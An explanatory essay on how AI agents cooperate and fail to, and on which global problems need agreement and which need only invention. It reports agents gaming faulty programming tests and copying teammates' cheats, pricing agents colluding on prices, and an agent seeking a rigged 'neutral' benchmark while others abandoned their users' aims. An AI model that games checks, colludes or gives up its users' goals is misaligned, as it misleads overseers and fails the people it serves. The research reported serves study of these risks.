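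Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had four agents choose between two options and gave some of the decisive facts to only one agent each. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models, over 400 runs per model.

Groups of AI agents can also struggle to cooperate because copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of 8 possible jobs. Giving each agent a different number, which gave otherwise identical agents a way to spread out, raised the average to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Different numbers didn't help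 Haiku agents, which all chose the same option regardless. Adding people can help too. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents on the same team can copy each other's bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

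In one experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

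Warnings from honest agents were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the task.

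Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Even so, a model that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents, so tests of single agents can make AI look better aligned than it will be in use.

### AI as a go-between

The more hopeful experiments mostly use AI that doesn't take sides. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system helps people who disagree about politics find a shared position. Participants give their opinions privately. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how much each person will like them. Participants then criticise the best draft, and the system revises it.

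*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the discussions left groups less divided, and the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

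These results show that AI can help people agree on a text, which is easier than getting them to pay for something because endorsing a statement didn't require anyone to give anything up. The critic Volpe objects that consensus isn't the purpose of democratic discussion, at least as Habermas understood it. People also may not want the help, since another study found them less willing to join AI-run discussions, especially if they already distrusted AI.

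Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people bargain in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address, with the outcome affecting their pay. In one group, GPT-4.1 then acted as a go-between. It interviewed both sides privately and proposed a better deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Pairs accepted 87% of these proposals. Pairs in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who had no go-between.

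Waiting until the price is settled encourages people to be honest. Before then, a buyer who needs the address urgently has to hide the deadline, because the seller could charge more. Afterwards, the buyer can mention it safely and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. GPT-4.1 rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Older software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one earlier study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one.

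But the sale was made up, and the instructions told participants that they weren't competing for the bonus. Free-riding is also impossible with two people, because neither gets the benefit of the new deal without signing it. With a clean-air agreement among thousands of people, those who don't sign can still benefit from the cleaner air.

### Agents that act for absent users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and their agent then bought and sold without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, though one bought its user a snowboard he already owned. Participants considered the deals fair on the whole, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

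Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. People with the weaker model didn't notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Krier expects good agents to become cheap enough for everyone, but until then, people may not realise they need a better one.

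The participants were volunteers from one company who each had $100 to spend, and their trades affected hardly anyone else. Real sellers would have more reason to manipulate the agents. An agent that is easy to deal with may also be a poor bargainer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions partly out of fairness.

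Agents can also represent people in a discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent learns their views, writes opinions for them and ranks possible joint statements. When the researchers analysed it, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Users can correct their agent afterwards, and a weekly email shows them something it did that may have misrepresented them.

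Agents wrote more similar opinions when they didn't ask their users than when they wrote after an interview on the topic, with average similarity of 0.745 and 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without asking users began with the same words. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. But if agents fill gaps in their knowledge with the model's own views, they may agree with each other when their users wouldn't.

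People may prefer to stay involved in negotiations. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, even though they got better results when AI negotiated for them.

None of these trials let someone stay out of an agreement and still enjoy its benefits, the situation in which the public goods model predicts that agreements will fail.

### Rules for groups of agents

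If well-behaved agents can still produce bad results together, better training of each agent may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents through explicit rules. The rules would cover who may do what, what others can observe, what consequences each action has, and how to record and review evidence. Monitors would watch the agents and hand out rewards and penalties. The aim is to make following the rules each agent's best choice, whatever its goals. Similarly, a fine for racing would make not racing the best choice for each of the two states with missiles.

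Pierucci and colleagues set out a theory that a companion paper applies to price fixing, where agents cooperate too well. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. Rules for agents therefore have to prevent some kinds of cooperation while encouraging others.

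*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* illustrates the need for rules with a Friday evening in San Francisco. AI booking agents reserve tables that their users may not want, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people can't get a table even though some are empty. The paper argues that competition would not eventually correct this. Competition can favour cooperation when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheats, but AI agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain or replace them. The paper therefore recommends reputation systems and other rules, as well as testing each AI among agents that adapt to what it does.

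A single well-aligned system couldn't race against itself or leave a job to another system, and people might find it easier to supervise. But the paper argues that it would still have to deal with people, companies and governments that react to what it does. If its alignment were slightly wrong, no independent system would be there to catch the mistake.

*Worse Together* gives the objection some support, since one coordinator usually did better than separate agents. But with the extra instructions, the clinic's separate agents did better than the coordinator. This shows that separate agents don't have to do badly, though it doesn't prove they are better, because a coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too. The choice between a coordinator and separate agents also depends on whether people are willing to share a system. A clinic can choose one system for all its patients,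 but two rival states would have to agree on who controlled it and which secrets to give it.

Agents may sometimes invent rules for themselves. In several runs of the programming conflict, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language made the program run best. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for. This ended the conflict, but a user who badly wanted to win might replace such an agent with a more stubborn one.

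## Which global problems need agreement and which need only invention

Some global problems can be solved without agreement between rival states. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 25 years, one rich country could build the spacecraft to deflect it, and would have strong reason to do so even if nobody else paid. The economist Scott Barrett uses this example in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* to show that global problems differ in whose effort determines the outcome. Widely shared AI should help far more with some of these problems than with others.

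### Whose effort counts

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a "best-shot" good, such as deflecting an asteroid, only the largest contribution matters. With a "weakest-link" good, such as a city wall, only the smallest contribution matters, because attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point.

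Suppose three countries put 9, 5 and 2 units of effort into a shared problem. The table shows what they achieve under each rule, and what changes if AI doubles their efforts.

| | Best effort counts | Efforts add up | Weakest effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| **AI doubles the strongest country's effort** | 18 | 25 | 2 |
| **AI doubles everyone's effort** | 18 | 32 | 4 |

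AI helps more with problems that need an invention than with problems that depend on the country making the weakest effort, though it would help equally with all three kinds of problem if it helped every country equally. The country making the weakest effort is often at war, or its people don't trust its officials, and AI does little about either. An invention needs only one person to succeed, and AI gives more people a chance of doing so.

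Large numbers also favour invention. If 190 laboratories each have a 1% chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one finds it is 85%. If 190 countries each have a 99% chance of containing an outbreak, the chance that they all contain it is 15%. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches a similar result for computer security. When people's costs differ, adding more people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their combined effort, but less reliable if it depends on the least careful person.

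Hirshleifer showed that free-riding should be a smaller problem for weakest-link goods, where nobody can leave the job to others, than for best-shot goods, where everyone hopes that somebody else will pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory. AI can get round free-riding on inventions by making them so cheap that somebody pays anyway. But a weakest-link good can fail even when everyone wants it, if one country can't do its part or the others doubt that it will.

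### Disease

A new drug needs only one inventor, but eradicating a disease can depend on every country. Smallpox killed over a million people a year when the eradication campaign began. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around him. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the campaign could have succeeded after that.

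Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s. Around 2008, Barrett named the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan as one of the places where the virus survived. Those are now the only two countries where wild polio is endemic. Afghanistan had 42 cases between January and late October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026).

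The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 shows the same problem at a larger scale. Neighbouring Uganda stopped its own transmission quickly and by late August had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). But the epidemic in Congo kept growing, and by 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases by then, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which is also the source for the Congo figures.

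WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the Ebola response in Congo. On 5 November an armed attack in North Kivu killed 66 civilians, including three health workers. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026) reports that the violence disrupted monitoring of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with patients. Of the 720 deaths Congo reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, where a better drug would have done little to help.

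AI could somewhat strengthen the weakest effort. A nurse working alone could get an expert diagnosis from a phone, and rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for clinics elsewhere, since an outbreak anywhere can reach them. But money and good advice can't end a war by themselves. WHO (2026) called in late November for both better security and faster research.

The research needs some agreement too. To make a vaccine, scientists need samples of the virus or its genetic sequence, and a country that supplies them may not be able to get the vaccine afterwards. An annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement would set terms for sharing samples, sequences and vaccines. Governments haven't finished it and now aim to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

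### Climate

Barrett considers climate change the hardest of these problems. No single project can fix it, and a country gains by staying out even if all the others cut their emissions. A treaty therefore has to attract most countries, make them comply and require deep cuts. Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed mainly because it gave countries no incentive to join, comply or make deep cuts. Canada signed it, but its emissions were more than 30% above its limit.

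Invention can shrink the problem without a treaty. In the earlier example, a country that spends 1 billion dollars on cutting emissions gets back only half a billion. If AI helped engineers make the same cut for 400 million, the country would do it out of self-interest, whatever its neighbours did. If clean power became cheaper than coal, even a government that cared nothing about the climate would want to switch.

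Any remaining emissions still add up. An existing coal plant may be cheaper to run than to replace, and people use more energy when it costs less. AI also uses a lot of energy. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

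That is nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year of extra electricity for AI. At roughly the recent world average of 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 0.17 billion tonnes a year, or just under half a percent of the world's energy emissions. AI may well cut emissions elsewhere by more than that. But other people bear most of the harm from each data centre's emissions, as they do with the haulage firm's lorries.

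A single country could try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might be cheap, but it could change the rainfall in other countries, and countries may not all want the same temperature. The difficulty then is to stop anyone from acting alone. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, treats such "mutual restraint" as a separate kind of problem.

### Destructive technology

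Widely shared AI helps destructive inventors in the same way it helps benevolent ones, because only one of them has to succeed. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore a weakest-link good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. As an illustration, if a billion people each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

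Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by baking sand in a microwave.

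Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no one can reliably stop states from harming each other. People also have many different motives, and a few would use a weapon that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom therefore examines much more effective policing and global governance. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. He recognises that such a system could help a tyrant, and nobody knows whether any technology still to be invented would by default destroy civilisation.

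Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers to make attacks fail. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. His proposal overlaps with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Buterin thinks defence also protects freedom, and gives Switzerland as an example, since its mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it govern itself locally.

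A good defence can turn a weakest-link problem into one that needs only an invention. If safety depends on every supplier of synthetic DNA screening its orders, the least careful supplier determines how safe everyone is. But an air filter that removes viruses protects the people in the office that installs it, even if a supplier abroad doesn't screen its orders.

How far this works depends on the offence-defence balance. In Varian's model, an attacker and a defender each choose how much effort to make. The attacker gives up if a unit of effort costs the defender less, relative to the value of what it protects, than it costs the attacker, relative to the value of success. The table applies this, with invented figures, to a hospital that values its systems at $10 million and a criminal who would gain $1 million by breaking in.

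| | Hospital's cost per unit | Criminal's cost per unit | Hospital's ratio | Criminal's ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | $1,000 | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | The criminal gives up |
| **AI helps only the criminal** | $1,000 | $50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | The attacks continue, though the hospital does all it can |
| **AI helps both** | $100 | $50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | The criminal gives up |

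AI that helps attackers and defenders equally may leave the outcome unchanged, but who uses it first matters a great deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The model also assumes that attackers compare costs with gains. No price may deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, and Krier accepts that such harms can't sensibly be priced.

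States also face the security dilemma, in which what one state builds for its own safety can alarm its neighbour. Verification could ease this. If a state could prove that it was building only vaccine factories and secure software, its neighbour would have no reason to respond with weapons. Both could then build as much protection as they needed, even if protection cost more than attack. Verification wouldn't work for a missile defence, because the neighbour could believe that the system only shoots down missiles and still fear a first strike.

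Buterin doesn't rely entirely on defence either. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. He would build the controls into the chips, but countries would have to agree to install them.

### The AI race

A pause in developing the most dangerous AI would also be a weakest-link good, because it fails if one leading developer carries on. Whether developers would want a pause depends on which game they are in. The two states with missiles are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who also described the security dilemma as a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch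 a hare. In this game, each side would stop if it were sure the other would too.

Here is an AI race of this kind, with invented numbers. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If p is the chance that B will stop, A can expect 4p from stopping and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so stopping is better if p is more than two thirds. Inspections that made each side confident enough that the other would stop could therefore end this race without fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone wouldn't work, because each side would still want to race even if it knew the other had stopped.

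The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all stop. If A has four rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four stop is about 66%, just under two thirds. A would carry on, even though each rival is probably trustworthy.

Developers have little to gain from building the most advanced AI first if they expect it to escape everyone's control. Their situation is then closer to a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. If they expect the AI to obey its owner and bring a decisive advantage, they are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Broadly aligned AI therefore makes winning more attractive and a pause harder to agree on. Slow takeoff has the opposite effect, because a lead of a few months is worth less when AI improves slowly.

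*The Tragedy of Productivity* scores several problems by how hard they are to coordinate on, and rates transformative AI as harder than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. It also rates AI as less favourable than past arms control on most of eight dimensions. The paper's theorems have computer-checked proofs, but the scores depend on its author's judgement and don't establish which game-theoretic model fits AI developers.

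Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause doesn't show which game it is in either, because in both games a company that stops alone does worse than one that carries on. Dropping the commitments might still do harm in a stag hunt, where a promise to stop can help reassure rivals. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and its organisers cited the February decision. A better test of Anthropic's preferences would be whether it accepted a pause that applied to all its rivals and that inspectors could verify.

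### Two rivals agree about cryptography

Rival AI companies can sometimes cooperate. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose. Both restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their switch to newer cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) calls the joint statement rare.

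Neither company had much to gain from refusing. Both depend on the internet, and each protects its own systems by switching, even if the other is slow to switch. They didn't have to stop building more capable models or give up customers. They argued against slowing legitimate research, on the grounds that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

The solution also existed already. The US standards agency NIST had published "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. Three days before the joint statement, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, had used Anthropic's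 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to back the US government's call for a faster switch.

It also helps that experts can sometimes check a claim about cryptography quickly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if a full attack runs within hours, anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys, though subtler results are harder to check. The public can't check the December findings because the companies haven't published their methods. But The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

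Barrett's book distinguishes agreements on common standards from agreements on mutual restraint, and the switch mostly requires the first kind. Once most websites and browsers use the new algorithms, the rest have good reason to follow. A pause in AI development would require mutual restraint, and each developer that stops gives the others more reason to continue by leaving them more of the market. The two companies did show some restraint by withholding their methods, but they had a government to report to and little to gain from publishing. The switch still has a weakest-link problem, because a hospital that keeps its old equipment will be exposed even after everyone else has switched.

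### What the scenario leaves unsolved

AI that works well for each user can do a lot about disease, climate and security through invention alone. The rest of each problem is hard for a different reason.

| Problem | What invention can do | What stays unsolved | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disease** | New drugs, vaccines and tests | Outbreaks in places at war or without trusted officials | The weakest country can't do its part, even if it wants to |
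| **Climate** | Clean energy cheaper than coal | Emissions that remain cheaper than the alternatives | Each country bears only part of the harm it causes |
| **Destructive technology** | Filters, vaccines and secure software | Weapons that are cheap to make and hard to defend against | A single person is enough to cause the harm |
| **The AI race** | Better ways to check what rivals are doing | A pause that all the leading developers keep | Some may not trust their rivals, and others may want to win |

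Disease is the easiest of these problems to reduce with wealth, because rich countries gain from helping poor ones. Climate change needs taxes or treaties with real penalties, but cheaper clean energy would make both easier to accept. Destructive technology and the AI race are the most worrying, because one failure could be irreversible, and wider access to better AI could make both harder to control.
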